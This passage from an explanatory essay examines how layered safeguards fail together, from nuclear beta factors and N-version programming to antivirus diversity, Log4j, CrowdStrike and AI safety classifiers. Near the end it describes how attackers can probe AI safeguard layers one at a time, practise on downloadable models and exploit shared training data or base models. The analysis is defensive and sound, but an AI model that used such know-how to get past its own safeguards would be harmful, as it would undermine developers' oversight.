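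Estimating these figures required judgment. Of the 279 dangerous hidden failures of shutdown valves in the study, 68 (24 percent) belonged to common-cause events, which is twice the suggested beta. That ratio exaggerates the danger, because the valves that failed together did not always back each other up. The number of common-cause events also varied greatly between installations, and some had none for certain equipment.

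Engineers without failure records can estimate beta with a checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) describes the method. An engineer answers 37 questions in eight groups, including whether redundant circuits sit on separate boards and whether different people maintain them at different times. Each answer earns points, and a table converts the total into a beta value. For sensors and for the valves or other devices that carry out a safety action, the result is always between 1 and 10 percent.

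All seven values that Hauge and colleagues suggested are above that maximum. They also criticize the checklist as insensitive because an engineer who separates two components may see no change in beta. Rao and colleagues object that the standard does not explain the basis for its scores. They propose 33 more questions and a maximum beta of 10, 20 or 30 percent, depending on the strength of the organization's safety culture. The extra questions may help engineers notice shared causes, but they do not make the resulting number more accurate unless someone compares it with actual failures.

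The IEC (2010) describes the method as one for hardware-related common-cause failures, so the method gives no beta for a programming error that affects two computers running the same software.

### An exact formula for two layers

The beta-factor model assumes something about how failures happen. For two layers, there is also a formula that assumes nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use it to describe pairs of safeguards around a language model. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each layer fails, then

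P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each layer scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it holds. The product of two layers' scores is 1 only if both fail, so its average is the probability of joint failure. Subtracting p₁p₂ from that probability gives the covariance, which measures how much more often the layers fail together than independence predicts. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the two scores, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives ρ. Solving for the probability of joint failure gives the formula.

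For two layers that each fail one time in ten, with ρ = 0.3,

P(both fail) = 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037.

The two layers fail together 3.7 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if they were independent. Once the first layer has failed, the second fails 37 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, so it still stops 63 percent of what gets past the first.

The same correlation increases the joint failure rate by a larger factor when the layers are more reliable. If each layer fails only one time in 100 and ρ is still 0.3, both fail about 0.31 percent of the time, which is 31 times the rate for independent layers. For the weaker layers, the factor was 3.7. When two layers have the same small failure probability, ρ nearly equals β, and the formula gives nearly the same result as the beta-factor model.

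A correlation can also be misleading when the layers differ in strength. Suppose one layer fails one time in 100 and the other one time in ten. If the weaker layer fails every time the stronger one does, it adds no protection, yet ρ is only about 0.30. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore warn against comparing correlations between pairs of layers with different failure rates. The conditional probability that the second layer fails once the first has failed, which is 100 percent in this example, is easier to interpret.

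The formula applies only when both layers face the same input. Finding one prompt that defeats the first safeguard and another that defeats the second does not show that any prompt defeats both. Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that deployed safeguards often run in sequence, and that an earlier one may change the text that reaches a later one. In that case, testers need to measure the later layer on the altered text.

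### What if nobody knows the correlation?

The individual failure rates still set limits on the joint failure rate:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

The rate at which two layers fail together is highest when every failure of the stronger layer coincides with a failure of the weaker one. The lowest possible rate is usually zero, meaning the layers never fail together. It is above zero only when the two layers' failure rates add up to more than 100 percent, because some failures must then overlap. If one layer fails 70 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, they fail together at least 30 percent of the time.

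If two layers each fail one time in ten, both may fail together anywhere from 0 to 10 percent of the time. A developer who knows only the individual rates can claim no more protection than the best single layer provides, even after adding eight more layers of the same strength. That claim also assumes that adding a layer doesn't weaken the ones already in place.

For three or more layers, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the layers fail together. Suppose three layers each fail on 100 of 1,000 requests, and each pair fails together on 37, as in the example above. If those 37 requests are the same for every pair, all three layers fail together 37 times, and the third layer adds no protection beyond the first two. If the three sets of 37 don't overlap, the three layers never all fail at once.

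| Out of 1,000 requests | Same requests for every pair | Different requests for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer fails | 100 | 100 |
| Each pair fails together | 37 | 37 |
| All three fail together | 37 | 0 |

Every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.3 in both columns, so a tester could tell the two cases apart only by recording how often all three layers fail on the same request. The number of probabilities to measure grows quickly with the number of layers. A full description of how seven layers fail together needs 127 probabilities, one for each possible combination of layers, and the individual and pairwise failure rates supply only 28 of them.

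The nuclear models avoid this by treating the components in a group as interchangeable. If every pair of pumps is equally likely to fail together, and so is every trio, a model of seven pumps needs only seven numbers. This is reasonable for identical pumps. But a safety classifier, a refusal-trained model and a human reviewer are not interchangeable, so an estimate of how often one pair fails together doesn't apply to another pair.

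### Can developers use these models for AI safeguards?

The arithmetic for two layers applies to both pumps and AI safeguards, but the estimates of beta are harder to apply to AI safeguards because they depend on conditions that the safeguards may not meet.

A pump that failed once in 1,000 demands last year will probably fail about as often next year if workers maintain it the same way. But AI developers often replace their models and classifiers, and each replacement may change a layer's failure rate and its correlation with the other layers. Even an unchanged classifier may fail more often if users start sending different kinds of requests.

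The NRC has collected data for decades on past events at reactors that use similar equipment, and its analysts still have few to work with. Nobody has a comparable record for AI safeguards. Developers can run thousands of test requests through a stack of safeguards in a day, while a plant cannot stage thousands of fires. But the tests measure how often the safeguards fail together only for the kinds of requests the testers thought to include.

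Analysts generally use beta for hidden causes they cannot list individually, and model known dependencies separately. Hauge and colleagues describe a plant where several emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire. Although this looked like a common-cause failure, the valves all drew hydraulic power from one unit, which workers had recently overhauled, probably leaving air in the lines. They conclude that calculations should ideally include the power unit as a separate component. Ma and colleagues recommend the same treatment for digital control systems on which many other components depend. When a second classifier sees only what the first has flagged, its dependence on the first is also a known part of the design, so a developer can calculate the effect without estimating a beta.

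Unlike the tsunami that flooded the emergency power supplies at Fukushima, an attacker can look for inputs that defeat a safeguard and use them repeatedly. A classifier that misses one dangerous request in 1,000 under ordinary conditions may miss nearly all of them once an attacker finds a wording that works, and keep missing them until the developer notices. A beta factor based on ordinary use would leave out the shared failures that occur when an attacker searches for inputs that get past several layers at once.

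## Do independently written programs fail independently?

Two computers that run the same program make the same mistake on the same input, as two navigation computers did aboard the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed having several teams write the program separately, in the hope that their mistakes would differ. This diversity is unusually easy to test, because researchers can run every version on the same million inputs and count how often they fail together.

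### Several programs and one vote

L. Chen and Algirdas Avizienis described N-version programming in 1978. Several teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, without talking to one another. All the versions run on every input, and a voter adopts the majority answer. A system with three versions fails only if at least two of them fail on the same input.

If three versions each fail with probability p and their failures are independent, at least two fail on the same input with probability 3p² − 2p³. For programs that each fail once in 1,000 inputs, this would happen about three times in a million.

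*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, describes how supporters used this arithmetic to argue that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One supporter suggested ordering versions by mail from hobbyists. Engineers were already using pairs of programs in real systems, including the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 and Swedish State Railways' signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

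### The 1986 experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, gave students at both universities the specification of a simple anti-missile system. The program checks simulated radar data against 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Many of the conditions are geometric, such as whether a set of radar points fits inside a circle of a given size. An earlier experiment had used the same task, so Knight and Leveson could remove ambiguities from the specification before they began.

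The students could consult any reference book but not one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program, because a common test would have filtered out mistakes that the programs shared. They ended up with 27 versions, 9 from Virginia and 18 from Irvine.

They then ran every version on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests. Each run produced 241 values, including the launch decision and the intermediate results behind it. A version counted as failing on an input if it crashed or got any of the 241 values wrong.

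Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs, including six that never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 percent. The programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. With the same individual failure rates, independent versions would have failed together on about 127, a figure also given in *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code.

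| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 1,255 | about 127 |
| Three or more | 704 | fewer than 1 |
| Eight | 2 | effectively none |

The difference between 127 and 1,255 is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to attribute to chance. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for this task, but said they did not know whether the result would hold for other tasks.

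About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer accounted for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180 degrees. One version with this fault failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those.

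In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart, so the programmers had not copied from one another or learned the same bad habit from one teacher. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

### The dispute over the result

Avizienis had proposed, as the "fundamental conjecture" of his method, that separate teams would seldom make errors that coincide. He and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, repeatedly attacked the experiment. After nearly five years, Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

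The critics argued that the experiment had tested casual classroom programming, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA experiments had also used students, and that their own programs were better. Their programs failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, compared with 27 percent in one of Kelly's UCLA experiments. Knight and Leveson conceded that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs.

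Joseph considered 200 test cases far too few for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson agreed, but the students had already tested their programs, and the 200 cases served only to decide which programs could enter the experiment. More testing might not have helped much, because Leveson and a colleague had found in a study of eight other programs that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures. Someone who overlooks a case when writing a program may overlook it again when writing the tests.

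The critics also thought that the specification, at only six pages, left little room for programs to differ. UCLA's later study of flight control software, in which teams used six programming languages, had a 64-page specification. Knight and Leveson answered that the extra pages specified which algorithms to use, and so made the programs more alike.

The most important disagreement was whether to count identical faults or wrong answers on the same input. The UCLA researchers found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting their programs, and took this as evidence against the 1986 result. But a voter compares the programs' answers, and two different faults can produce wrong answers on the same input. The UCLA papers did not report a statistical test of independence. In a larger follow-up sponsored by NASA, 60 programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions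 of an aerospace program (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). Kelly took part, and according to Knight and Leveson this team also rejected independence.

The critics therefore failed to show that independently written programs fail independently, but they had a better case about the size of the problem. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, found fewer shared faults in later experiments with stricter management, and argued that the anti-missile task may be close to a worst case. Many of its conditions ask whether any group of radar points meets some rule. A program that misjudges one group still gives the right answer if another group meets the rule. When no other group does, mistakes hidden in several versions appear together. This effect, which Bishop calls error masking,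 can make even unrelated mistakes cause failures on the same inputs.

### Some inputs are harder than others

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, working at NASA, had already given a mathematical reason to expect the 1986 result. They imagine a large population of programs that different people might write from the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) (theta) is the share of those programs that fail on it, so a difficult input has a high θ.

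Now pick two programs at random from the population, with no influence of one on the other. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². To find how often they fail together in use, average θ(x)² over all the inputs they will meet. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

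If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be (mean of θ)². The variance of θ adds to that probability and is never negative. It plays the same role as the covariance in the formula for two layers.

Suppose θ is 0.1 on 1 percent of inputs and zero on the rest. The average program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If two programs' failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.001² = 0.000001, or on one input in a million. But they can fail together only on the difficult inputs, where they do so with probability 0.1², so the actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or 100 in a million. The difference, 0.000099, is the variance of θ.

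Difficult inputs tend to make the two programs fail together, just as understaffed days did with the two checks on the imaginary hospital ward. When one program fails, the input is more likely to be difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too. In the example, that chance rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

Eckhardt and Lee conclude that independently written programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which they think unlikely in most applications. Low failure rates don't guarantee independence, because the chance that a program fails on a given input can be tiny on average and still vary a great deal between inputs. They also assume no contact between the teams, which favors diversity.

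The variation in difficulty matters more as the number of versions grows. In one illustration, Eckhardt and Lee assume programs that fail about twice in 10,000 inputs on average, and ask how many must vote to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Five would be enough if failures were independent, but with the spread of difficulty they assume, it takes 17.

Voting can make a wrong answer more likely. If an input defeats 60 percent of programs, a randomly chosen program has a 60 percent chance of getting it wrong, but a majority vote of three has about a 65 percent chance, and larger groups do worse.

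Reactor shutdown systems often have two separate channels instead, either of which can stop the reactor alone. Most layers around an AI model resemble this arrangement, since any one of them can block a harmful answer. Adding versions then never increases the chance that all fail, but it helps less than it would if failures were independent. In the example above, a third version reduces joint failures from 100 in a million to 10 in a million, whereas three independent versions would all fail on one input in a billion. If some inputs defeat every program that anyone would write, adding versions cannot bring the failure rate below the frequency of those inputs. The beta-factor model has a similar lower limit.

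An engineer can't use the formula to find how reliable a particular pair of programs is, because it describes averages over possible programs, most of which don't exist. Estimating θ for even one input would require many versions of the program.

### Can different methods beat independence?

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the teams draw on one population of possible programs. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller asked what happens if a manager makes the teams work differently, for example by assigning them different programming languages or ways of testing. An input that is hard for a team using method A may then be easy for a team using method B. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, give each method its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. The result is

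P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the two programs fail together less often than independence predicts.

The earlier example shows how much this requires. Suppose programs written by either method fail one time in ten on the 1 percent of inputs that are difficult for that method, and never elsewhere. How often a program written by one method fails together with a program written by the other then depends on how many inputs are difficult for both methods.

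| Share of A's difficult inputs that are also difficult for B | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| All | 100 |
| Half | 50 |
| One in 100 | 1 (same as independence) |
| None | 0 |

If only half of the inputs that are difficult for method A are also difficult for method B, programs using the two methods fail together half as often as they would if all the difficult inputs were shared, but still 50 times as often as they would if they failed independently. They match independence only if inputs that are difficult for B are no more common among those difficult for A than among inputs in general.

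Failures in different programs are sometimes negatively correlated. In a European project on reactor protection software, Bishop and his colleagues found pairs of faults in different programs that never struck together, because one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other only a correct 1 into a 0. This was unplanned, and the same project found other pairs that coincided far more often than expected by chance. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation when they applied their model to programs from the 1986 experiment. They found a negative one in an experiment with deliberately inserted errors, which Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) described as rather contrived in *Modelling software design diversity*. They saw no way at the time to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

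Still, if the individual versions are equally reliable, two programs written by methods that tend to produce failures on different inputs should fail together less often than two written by the same method. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that the same reasoning covers physical equipment whose chance of failure varies with its surroundings. Equal reliability matters because a much worse second method may produce versions that fail on different inputs and yet fail together with the first method's versions more often than two of the first method's versions would, simply because the worse ones fail so much. The same trade-off applies when choosing between two similar AI safeguards and two different ones of unequal quality.

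### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

Writing many versions of a program used to be too expensive for most projects, but coding agents (language models with tools for writing and running software) have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case test like the original one, and the researchers ran those 48 on a million inputs.

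Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The others had 429 coincident failures, far more than the roughly 115 expected if they failed independently. Using different programming languages did little to make the failures differ. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Identical failures were also common between programs from different agent systems.

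Ron and colleagues trace the shared failures mainly to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The most common mistake involved two conditions that depend on the smallest circle containing three given points. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is huge, while the smallest circle containing them is only about as wide as the distance between the two outermost points. A smaller group of failures arose because the specification didn't say which of two ways to measure an angle a program should use, and rounding makes the two disagree in borderline cases.

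Then the researchers formed every group of three programs from the 48 and let each group vote. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three failed on 131. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

However, one program failed on 10,469 inputs, which accounts for more than half of the 387 average. Without it, the remaining 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, not much worse than the voting groups. Voting suppressed the worst program's failures well, since no group of three failed on more than 419 inputs. It did much less against mistakes that many programs shared, and at least 5 percent of the groups failed on all 419.

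The experiment covers only one small program, and each combination of agent, model and language produced it once. The counts would change in another run. But the agents differed in maker, model and programming language, more variety than most teams of human programmers would have, and they still made the same mistake about circles.

### How much is diversity worth?

Both experiments report enough to compare three voting versions with what independence would have delivered.

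| Average failures per million inputs | 27 student programs (Knight and Leveson) | 48 agent programs (Ron and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | 387 |
| Three versions that vote | 37 | 131 |
| Three versions that vote, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

*The 1986 figures for three versions and both predictions under independence follow from the published failure counts.*

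The students' programs became about 19 times more reliable when three voted, and the agents' programs about three times. If the programs had failed independently, the gains would have been more than 600 times and more than 1,000 times, respectively. Bishop reports gains in other experiments that also fall well short of independence, about four times in the NASA follow-up and about 13 times in a study of flight control software. These are averages, and individual results varied widely. In the 1986 experiment, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

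Les Hatton, a software researcher, thought the disappointment over independence had gone too far. According to Ron and colleagues, he ran a partial replication with a different task and also found that versions did not fail independently, but he argued that multi-version systems may still be usefully more reliable. His argument is sound within its limits, because a system that fails a third as often is better, even if an unrealistic model predicted a larger improvement.

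Whether a second program is worth the money depends on what else the money could buy. Littlewood and colleagues point out that testing a single program brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear early and the rest are rare and hard to find. Past some point, a second program may reduce failures more cheaply than further work on the first. They cite an experiment in which a second version caught about 70 percent of the main version's failures. They also describe diversity as insurance against a version that turns out unusually bad, and this protection was much of what voting achieved for the coding agents.

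Diversity doesn't replace careful work on each version. Bishop calculates that if each program has an even chance of being free of faults, three programs that vote are no more likely to be right than one. If each has a 90 percent chance, voting cuts the risk of being wrong to about a third of a single program's risk, and at 99 percent to about a thirtieth. These figures assume that faults in one program are independent of faults in the others, but they show clearly enough that voting helps most when most of the versions are already good.

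Diversity also doesn't give engineers a shortcut to proving that a system is reliable. Littlewood and colleagues stress that engineers still have to test the combined system. To be 99 percent confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, testers need about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. For one in a million, they need about 4.6 million, whether the system contains one program or three.

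## What changes when an attacker is looking for a way through the layers?

Random tests don't show how well a system will withstand an attacker, because an attacker chooses the inputs. Someone who knew a single input on which two or more of Knight and Leveson's programs failed together could make those programs fail every time by sending it repeatedly.

People who protect computer networks have dealt with such opponents for decades, and they also rely on defense in depth.

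### How network security adopted the idea

According to Teitler (2016), in *DeMISTIfying Infosec*, the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) was the first to apply the military strategy to computer networks. In *Defense in Depth*, a short guidance paper written around 2000, the agency assumed that even the best security products have weaknesses and that an adversary will eventually find one. It therefore recommended placing several mechanisms between the adversary and the target. Each must present "unique obstacles" and should detect intruders as well as block them, so that an adversary who keeps trying is increasingly likely to be discovered.

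The agency named a first and second line of defense for each of five classes of attack. Against dishonest insiders, for example, the first line is physical security and staff vetting, and the second is access controls and audit records. The U.S. Department of Defense ordered a defense-in-depth strategy for its own networks. In August 2001 it issued a training disc, *Information Assurance through Defense in Depth*, for everyone who used its systems.

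Layers must differ from one another to present unique obstacles, and this requirement is easy to overlook. The NSA illustrates layering with two firewalls (filters that control which network traffic may pass), one at the network's outer boundary and one further in. If both run the same software with the same rules, whatever gets through the first will probably get through the second.

### Does probability still apply?

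Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probabilities apply to attacks, though some security specialists reject this because attacks are deliberate. "Deliberate" describes how a failure comes about, but the system's owner still doesn't know when the next successful attack will happen, and the attacker doesn't know the system's weaknesses. Probability here means strength of belief, since nobody can rerun an attack thousands of times to count how often it works.

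They concede that the numbers are hard to estimate, and nearly impossible for a one-off attack by a hostile government. They also accept that the odds change once intruders find a hole.

The value of redundancy also depends on the threat. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses and can stand in for one another:

- Fires or hardware faults at separate sites are nearly independent, so the chance of losing all 13 that way is negligible.
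- An attacker who has to guess a different, well-chosen password for each server needs about 13 times the effort.
- An attacker who finds one flaw present in all the servers needs hardly more effort for 13 than for one.
- If secretly corrupting a single server is enough to subvert the whole set, the extra servers give the attacker more ways in.

### A lock that gives away its digits

Even the password case offers less protection than it seems to. Thirteen passwords multiply the attacker's work by only 13, because the attacker can confirm each one separately. A single password 13 times as long would multiply the work by an astronomical number.

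A four-digit lock shows the effect on a smaller scale. If the lock gives no sign until the whole code is right, a thief may have to try all 10,000 codes (10 × 10 × 10 × 10). But if the lock is worn and each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief can solve one dial at a time, trying at most 40 settings (10 + 10 + 10 + 10).

Layered safeguards are much weaker when an attacker can test them one at a time. Suppose two independent layers each stop 99 attempts in 100. An attacker who sees only the final result needs about 10,000 attempts on average to get through both. An attacker who can find something that defeats one layer, and keep it while working on the other, needs about 200.

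An attacker's total work is the sum of the work needed to defeat each layer, rather than the product, only if the attacker can learn which layer stopped an attempt and can keep its progress against one layer while working on the next. In practice, the second condition often holds only in part, because an input altered to pass one check may start failing another. The total then falls somewhere between the sum and the product.

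Limiting the number of tries helps in either case.

| Tries allowed | Chance of opening a silent lock | Chance of opening a clicking lock |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 40% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 100% |

*For a random code. On the clicking lock, one try is one setting of one dial.*

If the lock jams after five tries, the clicks give the thief no advantage. If it jams after 20, they make success 200 times as likely. But a limit works only on attempts the defender can count, and a thief who owns an identical lock set to the same code can practice at home.

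### Many antivirus engines, one set of malware

To see how much real security products differ, researchers at City University London and their partners tested many antivirus engines on the same malicious programs. They collected the programs with decoy computers and submitted them every day to VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many vendors' engines. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, used malware from 2008, and Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013), in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, repeated the work with malware from August 2012. Both teams excluded engines that missed more than 10 percent of the malware, so that very poor products would not exaggerate the benefit of combining engines.

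| | 2008 malware | 2012 malware |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs | 1,599 | 922 |
| Engines compared | 26 | 35 |
| Single engines that caught everything | None | None |
| Pairs that caught everything | 25% | Under 12% |
| Groups of three that caught everything | 52% | Under 24% |
| Most engines to miss the same program on one day | 14 | 31 |

*A pair or group catches a program if any of its engines does.*

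Combining engines clearly helped. It also shortened the time at risk, because a user with several engines is exposed only until the fastest vendor recognizes a new program. But the same number of engines gave about half the gain in the second study, four years later, and at least one program got past 31 of the 35 engines.

The studies also leave out the hardest case, an attacker with a particular target who can check a new program against the popular engines before using it. The decoys caught malware that was already spreading. Neither team could measure false alarms, since every file was malicious. If each engine wrongly flags one harmless file in 1,000, ten engines that can each block a file may together flag as many as one in 100.

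### Choosing detectors when the attacker chooses the attack

The two detectors with the best average scores may not make the best pair. Littlewood and Strigini apply the covariance formula for two programs to detectors, with attacks in place of inputs. They recommend "tailored diversity", in which each layer is especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others.

Suppose two types of attack are equally common. Detector A misses 1 percent of type 1 and 40 percent of type 2, while detector B misses 40 percent of type 1 and 1 percent of type 2. A third detector, C, has the same miss rates as A. Assume the detectors fail independently within each type.

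| | A alone | A and C | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 attacks missed | 1% | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| Type 2 attacks missed | 40% | 16% | 0.4% |
| Average | 20.5% | 8% | 0.4% |

All three detectors have the same average, so ranking by average would not separate them. The choice of which two to combine matters more when there is an attacker. An attacker who discovers that type 2 works better will send only that type, which raises the miss rate for A and C from 8 to 16 percent but leaves it at 0.4 percent for A and B. Even if A's and B's failures within each type overlapped completely, the pair would miss only 1 percent.

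Littlewood and Strigini therefore want testers to report results by category of attack, since attackers control the mix. The categories have to be fine enough, though, because an attacker may find a weak spot within type 1 that doesn't show up in the 1 percent figure.

### Do different operating systems share the same flaws?

*Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) examined 2,270 security flaws that a U.S. government database recorded for 11 operating systems between 1994 and 2011. The paper considered a service that runs on four computers and still works correctly if an attacker takes over one. If the four are identical, an attacker who finds one unknown flaw can use it on all of them with little extra work. If they have no flaws in common, the attacker needs another flaw to take over a second computer, and the owner may repair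 the first flaw before the attacker finds it.

The table counts flaws that an outsider could use over the network against a server stripped of unnecessary applications.

| Pair of systems | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 183 | 138 | 85 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 62 | 90 | 33 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 28 | 69 | 13 |
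| Solaris and Windows 2003 | 108 | 138 | 1 |
| OpenBSD and Debian | 62 | 28 | 0 |

Operating systems shared many flaws if they had a common ancestor and few otherwise. Of the 55 possible pairs, 18 shared none. Only seven flaws affected four or more systems. One of these affected six, including systems from both the Windows and BSD families. It was in the code for TCP, a basic internet protocol that all of them have to implement, and it could disrupt a server but not expose its data.

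These counts may overstate the benefit of diversity. The database does not record every flaw, and Garcia and colleagues warn that it may list some under the name of a component instead of an operating system. Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues (2019) found in *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures* that the database treats the Linux kernel, the core of every Linux system, as a separate product. Once they included it, kernel flaws made up on average 40 percent of the flaws in three Linux systems. Missing kernel flaws may partly explain why the Linux systems shared fewer flaws than Garcia and colleagues expected. The counts could also understate the benefit of diversity, because one shared flaw may require a different attack on each system.

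### Log4j and a shared part

Log4j is a free software component that Java programs use to record their activity. A flaw in it, made public in December 2021, could let an outsider take control of a computer by sending text that Log4j would record. A vast number of products contained Log4j, often inside other components, and many companies did not know where they were using it.

Using different operating systems offered little protection against the Log4j flaw, because Java runs on all of them. Attackers could also reach computers that weren't directly exposed to the internet, since a message could pass harmlessly through an outer server and do its damage when a machine further inside logged it. Some security and monitoring products contained Log4j as well. Logging, which is part of the NSA's second line of defense against insiders, gave outsiders a way in. A company could not have found this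 shared component by listing its layers, even if they came from different vendors.

### CrowdStrike and a layer that caused the harm

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' computers a routine update of the rules that its Falcon software uses to recognize attacks. The new rules referred to a 21st value, but the software supplied only 20. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer. The program that should have rejected the faulty update also had a bug. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already crashed about 8.5 million computers. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, while airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

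The Falcon failure involved no attacker, and nothing harmful got past the other layers. A safeguard can fail open, by letting through what it should stop, or fail shut, by stopping what it should allow. Adding layers makes failing open less likely when the layers differ, but each new layer makes failing shut more likely. Falcon was also a common cause of failure, since one company's mistake reached thousands of organizations within the same hour.

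### Is one strong layer better?

Layering can be a poor use of limited money against a strong opponent. An intelligence service with a stock of undisclosed software flaws may get through ordinary firewalls, antivirus engines and access controls, so more layers of the same quality would hardly slow it down. One layer built to a much higher standard might stop it. Every added layer also brings unexamined interactions and code that can contain flaws, so a single simple defense is easier to check from end to end.

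Careful checking can miss a flaw, and a defense that relies on a single layer then has nothing behind it. Layers can also help without stopping an attack, by delaying it, forcing the attacker to spend more resources, and raising an alarm. If each of five layers has an independent 20 percent chance of alerting staff in time, an attacker who gets through all five still has a 67 percent chance of being caught. Alarms that all depend on one monitoring system would lose much of that benefit.

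This reply is strongest where someone watches the alarms and has time to act, and much weaker where one successful attack does irreversible damage within minutes. It doesn't justify neglecting the best layer in either case, and the IAEA's panel ruled out using later levels of defense to excuse weak earlier ones.

### What carries over to AI safeguards

A refusal written by an AI model often looks different from an answer that a separate classifier has cut off, so an attacker may be able to tell which layer intervened and use that to judge their progress. Using the same message for both would hide this, but honest users would get less explanation.

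Account reviews and bans limit how many times an attacker can try, so OpenAI's later review can matter even when each live safeguard is imperfect. But they miss attempts made outside the developer's own service. An attacker can practice on a freely downloadable model, and the results are useful to the extent that attacks work across models. A classifier's low average miss rate may also hide a category of requests where both the classifier and the model's refusals are weak. Testers who adapt their attempts to the defense come closer to what a real attacker would find.

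Developers also have to decide what happens when a classifier crashes. If answers go out unchecked, an attacker who can crash the classifier can remove that layer. If the system blocks answers instead, a faulty update can cut off every user at once, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers. Sending each update to a small share of users first would limit that damage, but leave everyone else without the new protection for longer.

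## What do AI safeguards share that could make them fail together?

AI safeguards may share dependencies that are as easy to overlook as the software library Log4j, from the text they were trained on to the people who maintain them. Researchers have shown in experiments that some of these can make safeguards fail together, but have only argued that others can.

| Shared cause | How it could defeat several layers | Evidence so far |
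|---|---|---|
| Training text | The layers lack the same knowledge or absorb the same planted documents | Experiments show models making similar mistakes |
| Base model | Assistant, classifier and grader inherit the same blind spots | Experiments show traits passing between related models; shared blind spots in safeguards remain a hypothesis |
| Written policy on harm | Every layer ignores a threat that the policy omits | Argument, with a close parallel in software experiments |
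| Labels and test prompts | Training leaves a gap, and the tests have the same gap | Partial, from tools that look for flaws in code |
| The protected model | Several layers depend on how one model behaves | Experiments |
| Servers, staff and deadlines | One outage or rushed release weakens every layer | Argument, with cases from other industries |

### Training text

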